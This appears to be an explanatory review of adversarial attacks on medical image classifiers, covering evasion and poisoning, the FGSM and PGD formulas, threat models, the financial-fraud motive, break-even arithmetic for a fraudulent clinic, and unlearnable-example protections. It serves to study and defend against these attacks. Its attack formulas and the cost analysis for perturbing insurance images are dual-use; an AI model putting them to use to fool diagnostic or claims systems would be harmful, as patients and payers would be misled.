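# Adversarial attacks on medical imaging models: evasion, poisoning and the assumed attacker

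## What are evasion and poisoning attacks on a medical image classifier?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture of part of a patient's body (a chest X-ray, a CT slice, a photograph of the skin or the retina, a scanned pathology slide) and returns a diagnosis, or the probability of one. Developers give a training algorithm a large set of images, each labeled with the right answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until its answers mostly match the labels.

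Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can make medical image classifiers give wrong answers, through either evasion or poisoning. An evasion attack deliberately changes an input after training so that a sound model gives a wrong output. A poisoning attack deliberately changes training images or labels so that the trained model behaves wrongly. A poisoned model can fail on a patient's unaltered image months or years after someone changed the training data.

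### One X-ray, from scanner to payer

An X-ray machine produces a digital file and sends it to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores the hospital's medical images and sends them to readers. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a PACS cannot operate in isolation. It connects to imaging devices, patient registries, worklists and archives, some of them in the cloud, and NIST warns that this complexity may give malicious actors an opening. For *CT-GAN* (2019), a study of fake tumours in CT scans, researchers attached an interception device to a CT scanner during a penetration test, or trial break-in, of a hospital network.

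Hospitals then send the image to the model in different ways. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department where each radiograph went to the PACS and an on-site AI server at the same time, and the server returned an annotated copy to the PACS. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a CT system in which the PACS forwards the finished study to a cloud server, and the results end up in the radiologist's report. A change made at the scanner reaches both the doctor and the model, whereas a change made on the way to the AI server reaches only the model, and the doctor sees the original image.

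*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* examines a pilot at a Singapore polyclinic, which began running a commercial model on all its chest X-rays in January 2025. The viewer shows a heat map and a table of findings alongside the image. If the output is "normal", the primary care doctor may act on it at once, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. If it is "abnormal", the image moves up the queue for a report the same day. Doctors can override either route. A false "normal" would therefore delay the radiologist's report and might wrongly reassure the doctor in the meantime, but a radiologist would still read the image.

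The last recipient is the payer, the insurer or public programme that pays the provider (the doctor or hospital) for the care. In the United States, the payment often depends on diagnostic codes, and insurers often require a particular test as proof. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation as well. Where a payer does so, the provider supplies the image that the payer's model reads, so a dishonest provider can alter the image without breaking into any system.

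An evasion attacker could thus alter the X-ray at the scanner, in the PACS, on the way to the model or in the file for the payer. A poisoning attacker instead alters the training data, which developers assemble by collecting old images from hospital archives or public collections and labelling them. Finlayson and colleagues, for instance, trained all three of their test classifiers on publicly available retinal, chest and skin images. Anyone who can edit the archive, the labels or the public collection could poison the training data. Our X-ray may also be added to a training set once a radiologist has reported it, so a change to the stored file could serve either kind of attack.

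### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

"This model can be attacked" is not a very informative sentence until one adds by whom. Security researchers therefore state a threat model: what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the current NIST taxonomy for this. (NIST has posted small corrections to Vassilev and colleagues since March 2025, but no new edition.)

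Attacks on a medical image classifier can be grouped by the kind of damage the attacker wants to do. An attack on availability stops other people from getting reliable service from the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as "healthy" for a patient with a collapsed lung. Attacks on privacy, which extract information about patients or the model itself, are a separate field of study.

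The taxonomy lists six entries under attacker capability. An attacker may control the training data, the images that the trained model classifies (NIST calls these testing data), the model's parameters or its source code, or may only be able to query the model and see its outputs. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training images but not their labels. Evasion requires control of the image being classified. Poisoning with altered data requires control of some training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors, a form of poisoning, are the only attacks in the literature that need both kinds of control.

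Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture (the layout of the network) and its weights. A black-box attacker cannot see the weights, and commonly trains a surrogate model, prepares the attack on that, and relies on transferability, the degree to which an attack prepared on one model works on another. NIST's taxonomy has a grey-box category in between, which includes attackers who know the architecture but not the weights. Medical papers use these terms more loosely. For example, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) uses "black-box" for any attacker without full access to the target model.

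White-box attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues justify them as a test against the worst case, while Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box setting the most realistic one for medical systems. A complete threat model might describe a clinic employee who wants healthy chest X-rays to be classified as pneumonia, can edit image files before the model processes them, and has never seen the model's weights. In NIST's terms, this is an integrity violation with control of testing data and black-box knowledge.

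### The two standard evasion formulas

Let $x$ be the original image, written as a long list of pixel values, and $y$ its correct label. Let $f_\theta$ be the model, with $\theta$ standing for all its weights. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ by three conditions:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon$$

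Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change added to the image, and $d$ measures how far the altered image is from the original. The usual choice for $d$ is the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. With this choice, epsilon ($\epsilon$) is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

An epsilon value can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is stated. One grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

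The perturbation does not change the medical content, so an X-ray that showed pneumonia still shows it. Bortsova and colleagues distinguish this from manipulations that add or remove signs of disease. A scan tampered with in that way can also mislead a human reader.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds a perturbation in one step:

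$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero). The result is multiplied by $\epsilon$, so practically every pixel gets lighter or darker by the full amount allowed.

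The gradient only describes the loss close to the original image, though, and a single large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

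$L$ is the same loss as before, written with a different letter. $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, normally smaller than $\epsilon$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, here all those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any image outside the allowed set to the nearest one inside. For a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.002$, a pixel that starts at 0.500 can rise to 0.510 in five steps but no further, and it may fall later if the gradient changes sign. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. A single step from the original image with $\alpha = \epsilon$ gives FGSM.

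Both formulas push the image away from the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces $y$ with that label and reverses the sign of the step.

An experiment by Mądry and colleagues supports using PGD as a yardstick. They started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. They did not claim to have proved this, and their experiments used small pictures of digits and everyday objects.

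### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier makes the arithmetic easy to see. In an invented example, the classifier takes a chest X-ray of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score $s$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability of disease. A healthy patient's X-ray gets a score of −3, which is a probability of 5%.

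Now the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, brightening it where the weight is positive and darkening it where the weight is negative. Each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and there are a lot of pixels:

$$50{,}176 \times 0.0002 \approx 10$$

The score rises from −3 to +7, and the probability of disease from 5% to 99.9%.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, again by 0.01. Most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total is only 224 × 0.0002, or about 0.045, because it grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Raising the score from −3 to 0 would take a random change 67 standard deviations above the mean. The directed change is 224 times as strong as a typical random one, though both move each pixel by the same amount. Changing every pixel by even one grey level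 in the worst direction would raise this patient's probability of disease to about 72%.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalized the argument to $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$. The score can move by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. They also tested FGSM on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With an epsilon of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That epsilon is much larger than 0.01, and the images have far fewer pixels than an X-ray.

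This explanation is less certain for deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave evidence against this. An image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The sum above shows how many small changes can combine into a large one, but it probably doesn't fully explain why the attack works on a modern classifier. Whatever the reason, the attack does work on deep networks. In the 2014 experiments, a neural network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at the same epsilon of 0.25.

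### What poisoning changes

Training chooses the weights that make the average loss over $N$ training images as small as possible:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

An evasion attacker leaves the trained weights $\theta^{*}$ unchanged and alters a new image. A poisoning attacker alters some of the training images $x_i$ or labels $y_i$, so the training algorithm returns different weights even though it runs as its developers intended.

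Vassilev and colleagues classify data poisoning by its effect. General degradation, or availability poisoning, lowers performance on all cases until the model is useless. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few cases the attacker has chosen. A backdoor leaves the model behaving normally unless an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, such as a small patch.

The crudest poisoning method is to flip labels in the training data, for example by marking diseased images as healthy. Reducing the classifier's overall performance this way may require flipping a large share of the labels, and developers who watch the usual performance figures will normally notice the drop. If the attack causes errors only on a few chosen cases, average performance barely changes.

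### How researchers score an attack

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered X-rays correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. Suppose an attacker then alters 200 X-rays of sick patients, and the model labels 180 of them healthy. The attack success rate is also 90%, but if the model had labeled 20 of those 180 healthy before they were altered, the attack changed only 160 answers. Some studies exclude such cases from the count and others do not, so it is worth checking which method a study uses.

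Medical papers also report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, regardless of where the clinic sets its cut-off between normal and abnormal. An attack can push AUROC well below 0.5, whereas a model that simply couldn't tell diseased cases from healthy ones would stay near 0.5. At 0, every healthy case scores above every diseased one.

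### From spam filters to X-rays

Vassilev and colleagues trace the theory of evasion attacks back to 1988. Practical work on evasion began in 2004, when two groups showed that spammers could get past linear spam filters by altering their messages. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and one on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2013 two teams, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples, and Szegedy's team did so for deep networks that classify images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) followed at the end of 2014.

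Poisoning attacks were demonstrated on healthcare models before evasion attacks were. Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues attacked models trained on medical data sets in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015). The first backdoor in an image classifier, BadNets, dates from 2017 and did not involve medicine.

Research on adversarial attacks reached medical imaging in 2018. Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD against classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and Bortsova and colleagues list two other studies from that year on attacks against chest X-ray models, one of which also covered brain MRI. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no earlier machine-learning work that thoroughly discussed the threat to medicine, and they focused their own discussion on billing and fraud.

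## Why did the studies assume an attacker who stands to gain?

Finlayson and colleagues showed by experiment that three medical image classifiers fail under attack, but such experiments cannot show that anybody would want to attack one. They drew the motive from the economics of American health care, arguing that somebody stands to make money from the wrong diagnosis. Much of the later literature has adopted this argument.

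### Fraud, billing codes and drug trials

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, or 17.8% of its GDP. Finlayson and colleagues cited a finding that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time, and an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues put fraud at $250 billion. Both fraud figures come from the same 2014 article in the *BMJ*. Bortsova and colleagues later used a worldwide figure of $455 billion, or 6.19% of health spending, which covers error as well as fraud.

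Some providers practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive diagnosis or procedure than the facts support. Payers respond with staff and software that look for unjustified codes. In the 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that payers would also demand an algorithm's confirmation. Anyone who could then change the algorithm's output without detection could redirect billions of dollars. The group expected this to tempt payers as well as providers.

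Drug companies have money at stake too. The preprint cites a study that put the median revenue of a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was increasingly accepting indirect measures of how patients respond to a drug, including measurements on medical images. If an algorithm made those measurements, a company could change its trial's result by altering the images, even if the FDA checked that each image came from the right patient.

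Finlayson and colleagues also gave reasons to think that a cheat would succeed. Specialists often disagree about what a medical image shows, so an attacker who alters only borderline cases gives a human reviewer little reason to object. Hospitals are slow to replace software. In 2013, most American hospitals still coded diseases with a scheme published in 1978, and a weakness in a medical model might also persist for years.

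The fraud figures show that many people in health care cheat for money, but they are weaker evidence that any of them would do it by perturbing images. The $272 billion estimate is for 2011, seven years before the FDA first approved an image model that makes a diagnosis without a doctor, so the fraud it covers did not involve attacks on such a model.

### Who gains from which false output

The preprint describes four hypothetical attackers. In each case the model has passed extensive testing and is in routine use, and a payer or regulator relies on its output.

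| Attacker | Image | False output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist whom insurers pay per procedure | Photograph of a harmless mole | Melanoma | Payment for unnecessary surgery |
| Company that runs a cancer drug trial | Chest scan taken to measure tumours | Less tumour than the patient has | A positive trial and a better chance of approval |
| Insurer | Retinal photograph with mild disease | No diabetic retinopathy | Fewer eye operations to pay for |
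| Ophthalmologist | Every retinal photograph from the clinic's camera | Diabetic retinopathy | Presumably, more treatment to bill for |

Finlayson and colleagues based the dermatologist in their scenario on a real one in Florida, who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. He did this without an adversarial attack. The scenario supposes that insurers respond to such cases by running every skin photograph through a melanoma model, and that a dishonest dermatologist then perturbs the photographs to fool the model.

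The insurer would want the opposite result. Government guidelines might oblige it to cover surgery whenever an approved model confirms diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. It can't change the guidelines, but it could perturb the mildly positive images until the model classifies them as healthy. The ophthalmologist would attach an adversarial patch to the camera lens instead of altering image files. The patch is a pattern that pushes the model towards one answer whatever else is in the picture.

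The trial scenario is the furthest from what Finlayson and colleagues tested. Their chest model distinguished collapsed lungs from normal ones on plain X-rays, whereas the trial would need a model that measures tumours, typically on CT. In the *Science* article they changed the scenario slightly, so that the company perturbs only the images taken after treatment to make the drug appear to have worked. They also allowed that some companies would want the money, while others might "adjust" a borderline result for a product they believed would save lives.

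### From images to insurance claims

The *Science* article gives much less space to images than the preprint did. Finlayson (2019) explained in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that he and his colleagues had written the preprint for researchers in machine-learning security, who at the time worked mostly on images. After some readers objected that the attacks were unrealistic, the team looked at where the health industry was actually using machine learning. Most of it was inside insurance companies, which used it to make initial decisions to approve or deny claims. Providers were already shaping their claims to get past these systems, and hospitals were spending up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing.

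One example in the *Science* article shows that this can be done without lying. Metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure and obesity, has its own billing code. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill for the component diseases, such as hypertension, instead of using that code for obese patients, because insurers were likely to deny the claim. Every code on the resulting claim is true, and the doctor has only left out another true one. The article also gives a hypothetical case in which a patient badly needs an opioid painkiller but an insurer's risk model would block the prescription. To help the patient, the doctor types phrases or codes into the record that she knows will get it approved.

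In his FAQ, Finlayson defends a broad definition of an adversarial attack that includes any data crafted to influence a model, however simple the method. By that definition, there are clearly many attackers with a motive. But they try out combinations of billing codes to see which ones get paid, which Finlayson called "fairly boring" from a technical point of view. The evidence from claims supports the general point about incentives much better than it supports the idea of a doctor computing gradients to alter an X-ray.

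Researchers have since attacked claims models with more elaborate methods. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, used a generative network to produce fraudulent claims that a fraud detector classified as legitimate, and reported a 99% success rate. Their attacker knew neither the training data nor the model's internals. The detector's inputs were insurance records, not images.

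### Ransom, elections and murder

*CT-GAN*, which concerns tampered scans, has a much longer list of motives. Its table of attackers includes ideology, politics, money, fame or attention, and revenge. It sets these against nine goals: stealing somebody's job, affecting an election, removing a leader, sabotaging research, falsifying research, holding data hostage, committing insurance fraud, murder and terrorism. The table also shows the harm each goal involves (physical, mental or monetary) and whether the attacker needs a particular patient or can use anyone who comes in for a scan.

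The researchers described scenarios for three of these goals. Someone who wants to influence an election adds a tumour to a candidate's CT scan, and the candidate withdraws after being diagnosed with cancer. An extortionist alters a few scans in a hospital's archive and demands payment for revealing which ones. A policyholder adds an injury to their own scan and claims on a disability policy. Many of the goals don't require treatment for the false disease, since the fright and the months of follow-up scans are enough to disrupt a person's life.

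The motives in *CT-GAN* don't automatically apply to perturbations. A tampered scan is meant to mislead the radiologist as well as any model, so the attacker can gain even if no payer or regulator uses AI. A perturbation would be of little use against the election candidate, whose radiologist would see healthy lungs on the scan. An attacker gains from a perturbation only if somebody acts on the model's output without looking carefully at the image, which is why Finlayson and colleagues needed payers that demand algorithmic confirmation for their argument.

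In the FAQ, Finlayson also wrote that attacks intended to hurt people might be possible in theory but were not "particularly likely". He pointed out that ways of hacking pacemakers had existed for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to use them.

### How later papers inherited the premise

Dong and colleagues consider financial gain possibly the biggest incentive to attack healthcare systems, and mention terrorism and unfair competition as motives that might come later. They support this with the scale of health insurance fraud and two earlier papers, one of them the 2018 preprint. The ranking is a judgement about likely motives and is not based on a count of real attackers.

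Bortsova and colleagues also adopted the financial argument and extended it to false referrals and unnecessary prescriptions. They pointed out that people with a financial interest in a patient's diagnosis, such as doctors and trial companies, would already be inside the healthcare system, whereas attackers who exploit weak hospital security would mostly be outsiders who would have to break in first.

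Other papers repeat the premise more briefly. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of attacks in ophthalmology, restates Finlayson's incentive argument and the eye-surgery scenario. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack* (2023), a study of a model that detects COVID-19 on CT, names medical fraud as a real-world risk, in which someone alters an uninfected patient's scan to obtain "high health insurance premiums" (presumably payouts, since the insured person pays the premiums). *Medusa* (2025) attacks a system that looks up related medical material before it writes a report on an image. Its attacker fabricates evidence of a misdiagnosis to claim money from the hospital or public insurance. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) applies the premise to text models and lists drug companies and healthcare providers among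 those who might attack them to advance their own interests.

The premise has become a little firmer over time. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) described the risk of adversarial attack as "somewhat theoretical at present". *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the economic incentives as "real", but gives hypothetical examples, in which a model validates a fraudulent claim or a perturbed scan gets past a screening system. The same passage credits Finlayson and colleagues with covering genomics, although their experiments involved only retinal, chest and skin images.

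### Why not submit another patient's scan?

A dermatologist who wants an insurer's model to find a melanoma could send in a photograph of someone else's melanoma, which is easier than computing a perturbation. If the substitution works, the dermatologist doesn't need an adversarial attack.

Finlayson and colleagues anticipated this in the preprint. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so a payer could compare a new image with earlier ones of the same patient, or search past submissions for images of the same body. Either check would make it hard to keep swapping images, but neither would stop a perturbation, because it leaves the identifying features intact.

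In the *Science* article this became an escalation. Fraudsters first submit photographs of other patients' moles, and they move on to imperceptible changes only after insurers respond with human audits or technical tests of identity. Perturbations thus become attractive only if a payer uses an image model and checks identity but still can't detect edits to the file. The identity checks also have gaps, because a new patient has no earlier image for comparison and a search of past submissions can't find a photograph that nobody has submitted. A clinic with its own stock of melanoma photographs might be able to keep substituting them for quite some time.

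Finlayson's FAQ gives a different reply, about conscience and the law. He argued that doctors may be reluctant to send an insurer a plainly fake image but comfortable rotating or rescaling a real one, or choosing the most favourable of several pictures of the same patient. Rotation alone can change a model's output, and a dermatologist could always say the camera happened to be at that angle.

This is plausible about doctors, but it does little to explain the attack that most imaging papers study. The *Science* article itself classes deliberately crafted noise as "overt fraud". A doctor who wouldn't send a stranger's photograph has no obvious reason to feel better about sending a perturbed one. Picking the best of several unaltered photographs isn't an evasion attack in the sense used here, because nobody has changed an input.

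Finlayson conceded that attacks on imaging systems were the part of the argument where he and his colleagues got "explicitly" hypothetical, and he didn't think them "that realistic today". He had looked for insurers or regulators that used image models to approve anything and had found none, though he expected this to change as the FDA approved more models. The *Science* article acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre where two of the article's authors worked, wrote in its summary that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

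### A break-even calculation

Even where a payer does rely on an image model, an attack has to earn back its cost. Suppose a clinic charges $600 for a procedure, and an insurer's model denies payment 30% of the time. The clinic can't tell in advance which images the model will reject, so it perturbs all of them, including the 70% for which the insurer would have paid anyway. A successful attack therefore brings in an extra 0.30 × $600 = $180 on average.

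If the preparation costs $20,000, including a programmer, a surrogate model and the images to train it on, the clinic breaks even at the 112th image, at $180 per image. A busy practice might reach that number within weeks.

That is before any penalty, and it assumes that every attack works. A more general formula for the number of images is

$$n = \frac{C}{s\,d\,v - q\,F}$$

where $C$ is the cost of preparation, $s$ the attack success rate, $d$ the share of claims that the model would deny, $v$ the fee, $q$ the chance per image that the insurer catches the clinic, and $F$ the penalty. If only 60% of attacks succeed, the clinic needs 186 images. If they all succeed but the clinic faces a penalty of $500,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance per image of getting caught, it needs 154. Once that chance reaches about one in 2,800, the expected gain is gone and no number of images will recover the cost.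 The formula also flatters the attacker by treating the whole fee as profit, when the procedure itself takes staff time and materials.

The attack is most profitable for the people the model is meant to stop. An honest clinic has little to gain from fooling a good model, which would deny few of its claims. If nearly all of a clinic's procedures are unnecessary and the model would deny 90% of them, each success is worth $540 and the clinic breaks even after 38 images. Large organizations profit more than small ones because they can spread the cost of preparation over more claims. Anyone who could buy the attack ready-made would also profit more, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues thought modern software could commoditize it fairly easily.

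The same formula applies to substitution. A swapped image costs almost nothing to prepare, so without penalties it is always more profitable than a perturbation. Now suppose that identity checks catch one swapped image in 1,000. With the same $500,000 penalty, each swap has an expected cost of $500 against a gain of $180, and the perturbation becomes the better choice for the attacker. The case for assuming an attacker who perturbs images for profit therefore depends heavily on how much less likely a perturbation is to be caught than a swapped image, which Finlayson and colleagues did not estimate.

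### Does the premise fit poisoning?

In an evasion attack, the clinic alters an image and the insurer pays the claim soon afterwards. A poisoning attacker pays at the start, and any gain comes only after developers have collected the data and trained, tested and sold the model, and a payer has started to use it. Suppose the clinic spends the same $20,000 on poisoning a training set, with a one-in-five chance that the resulting model will decide its claims. The expected return per claim falls from $180 to $36, so the clinic needs 556 images to break even instead of 112, and it may have to wait years before it can submit the first.

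Still, some reviews apply the financial argument to both kinds of attack. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (2021), written for radiologists, describes poisoning and evasion together and gives one reason to worry about both, namely that algorithms may soon influence diagnosis, reimbursement and insurance. *Rebirth of Distributed AI* (2021) applies the argument about insurers to federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images, and then discusses defences that work during training. Extending the financial argument to poisoning is doubtful, because the attacker faces a long and uncertain wait between the effort and any gain.

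Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, matched attackers to attacks more carefully. They listed five kinds of attacker:

- Patients might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a disease, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery.
- Doctors, nurses and other practitioners might want to charge for unnecessary treatment or commit insurance fraud.
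- Companies that supply the model could in principle control both it and its training data, though researchers usually assume that they leave the model alone and merely snoop.
- Insurers and similar organizations may have the strongest monetary incentive of all, but they have little access to the models and would probably need an accomplice.
- Cybercriminals break in from outside, often through a PACS or an outdated operating system.

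Chang and colleagues described possible motives for evasion by patients, practitioners and cybercriminals. They attributed training data poisoning to cybercriminals aiming to disrupt the hospital's services. Disruption can still be profitable, as ransomware shows. But a hospital pays a ransom to get its systems back, whereas Finlayson's dermatologist profits from a specific wrong answer about a particular mole.

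The assumption that the attacker stands to gain fits best where the same party supplies training images and later submits claims. A hospital that contributes scans to a model and then bills an insurer that uses it could alter both training data and inputs, as a backdoor requires. It could reuse the same trigger across claims, without a surrogate model or a new calculation for each image. But it would have to guess, years ahead, which model the insurer would buy. Sabotaging a competitor or harming a group of patients seems a more natural motive for poisoning, since neither depends on the attacker's own claims.

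### Attacks with no malicious party

Much of this research would be worth doing even if no such attacker existed. Dong and colleagues list assessing robustness as a possible reason for attacks, alongside manipulating medical outcomes. Finlayson's FAQ similarly argues that adversarial methods measure a model's worst-case performance and show that it hasn't learned which changes to an image should not affect its output. This matters when deciding whether to trust the model in a safety-critical setting.

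If a model passes a worst-case test by withstanding every change of up to two grey levels per pixel, it will also withstand scanner noise of that size, whatever the pattern. But the *Science* article puts the probability of adversarial noise arising by chance at near zero, so a model that fails every PGD attack may still cope perfectly well with ordinary noise. *CoRPA* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, raises a related concern that adversarial examples may not represent the threats a model would meet in a clinic. Its method perturbs a vector of concepts and uses a generative model to produce the altered X-ray.

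Some researchers have gone further and turned poisoning into a form of protection. Hospitals and universities publish image collections for research, and some of them fear that companies will use the images to train commercial models without permission. In 2021 Huang and colleagues proposed "unlearnable examples": before publication, the owner adds a small perturbation to every image, so that a model trained on the collection performs badly on normal images. The usual method looks for perturbations $\delta_i$ that solve

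$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here the data owner chooses the perturbation that minimizes the model's loss, whereas an evasion attacker chooses one that maximizes it. The perturbation then predicts the label, so the model learns to rely on it without learning much about the disease. The model fails on unaltered images because they lack the perturbation.

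Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Unlearnable Examples*, adapted this to medical images, which often contain large empty areas. They ranked pixels by gradient size and perturbed only the most influential ones, so the protection survives when someone crops away the background. They call their method a data poisoning approach, but they call the party who carries it out a "defender". This defender can alter the images before release and doesn't know which model the unauthorized user will train. A poisoning attacker with control of training data and black-box knowledge would be in the same position but have a different purpose.

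The newest version, *VoxShield* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), protects three-dimensional scans used for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour. Models for 3D scans rely on neighbouring slices looking alike, so the researchers designed a perturbation whose texture changes sharply from each slice to the next. It changed no pixel by more than 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the damage with the Dice score, which is 100% when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0% when the two don't overlap. Training on protected data cut the score from 80.0% to almost zero on MRI scans of brain tumours, and from 88.6% to 6.8% on abdominal CT. With the best of the older methods they compared, the scores were 40.2% and 26.3%. Three other network designs, which the researchers hadn't used to compute the perturbation, also scored below 11% on the CT data.

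NIST calls this availability poisoning. A fraudster would avoid it because developers would notice, but the data owner is happy for them to notice.

*Securing Biomedical Images from Unauthorized Training with Anti-Learning Perturbation* (2023) reports that adversarial training, in which developers deliberately train on perturbed images, weakens the protection. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that existing methods also lose much of their effect when the unauthorized user starts from a pretrained model, whose earlier training on images lets it learn the real content and ignore the shortcut. Starting from a pretrained model is common in medical imaging. All three classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues attacked in 2018 began as networks pretrained on everyday photographs.

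## How much damage can an attacker do with full knowledge of the model?

In the 2018 preprint, researchers with full access to the weights made all three pretrained classifiers get every answer wrong.

### Three classifiers, no correct answers

Finlayson and colleagues chose three tasks in which deep learning already had well-known successes. One classifier detected diabetic retinopathy of grade 2 or worse in retinal photographs, one detected a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in magnified skin photographs. Each was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, which analyses an image by sliding small learned filters across it. On unaltered images, their performance was fairly close to that of the published systems they were meant to reproduce. The retinal model had an AUROC of 0.910, against 0.936 for the original, and the chest model did slightly better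 than its original. The skin model was weaker, at 0.86 against 0.91–0.94.

The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with an epsilon of 0.02 and steered every image towards the wrong answer. For the transferred attacks, they used a surrogate model with the same architecture, trained separately for each task. The table shows accuracy, with AUROC in brackets, for these attacks and for the patches described below.

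| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Natural patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
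| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

Random guessing would get about half of these two-way questions right, so an accuracy of 0% means that the attacker decides the answer. Checking for low confidence would not have caught the attacks, because the models' confidence averaged 100.0% on the attacked images and 90.4% to 96.1% on the unaltered ones. Finlayson and colleagues called the perturbations imperceptible, but this was their own "qualitative" judgement.

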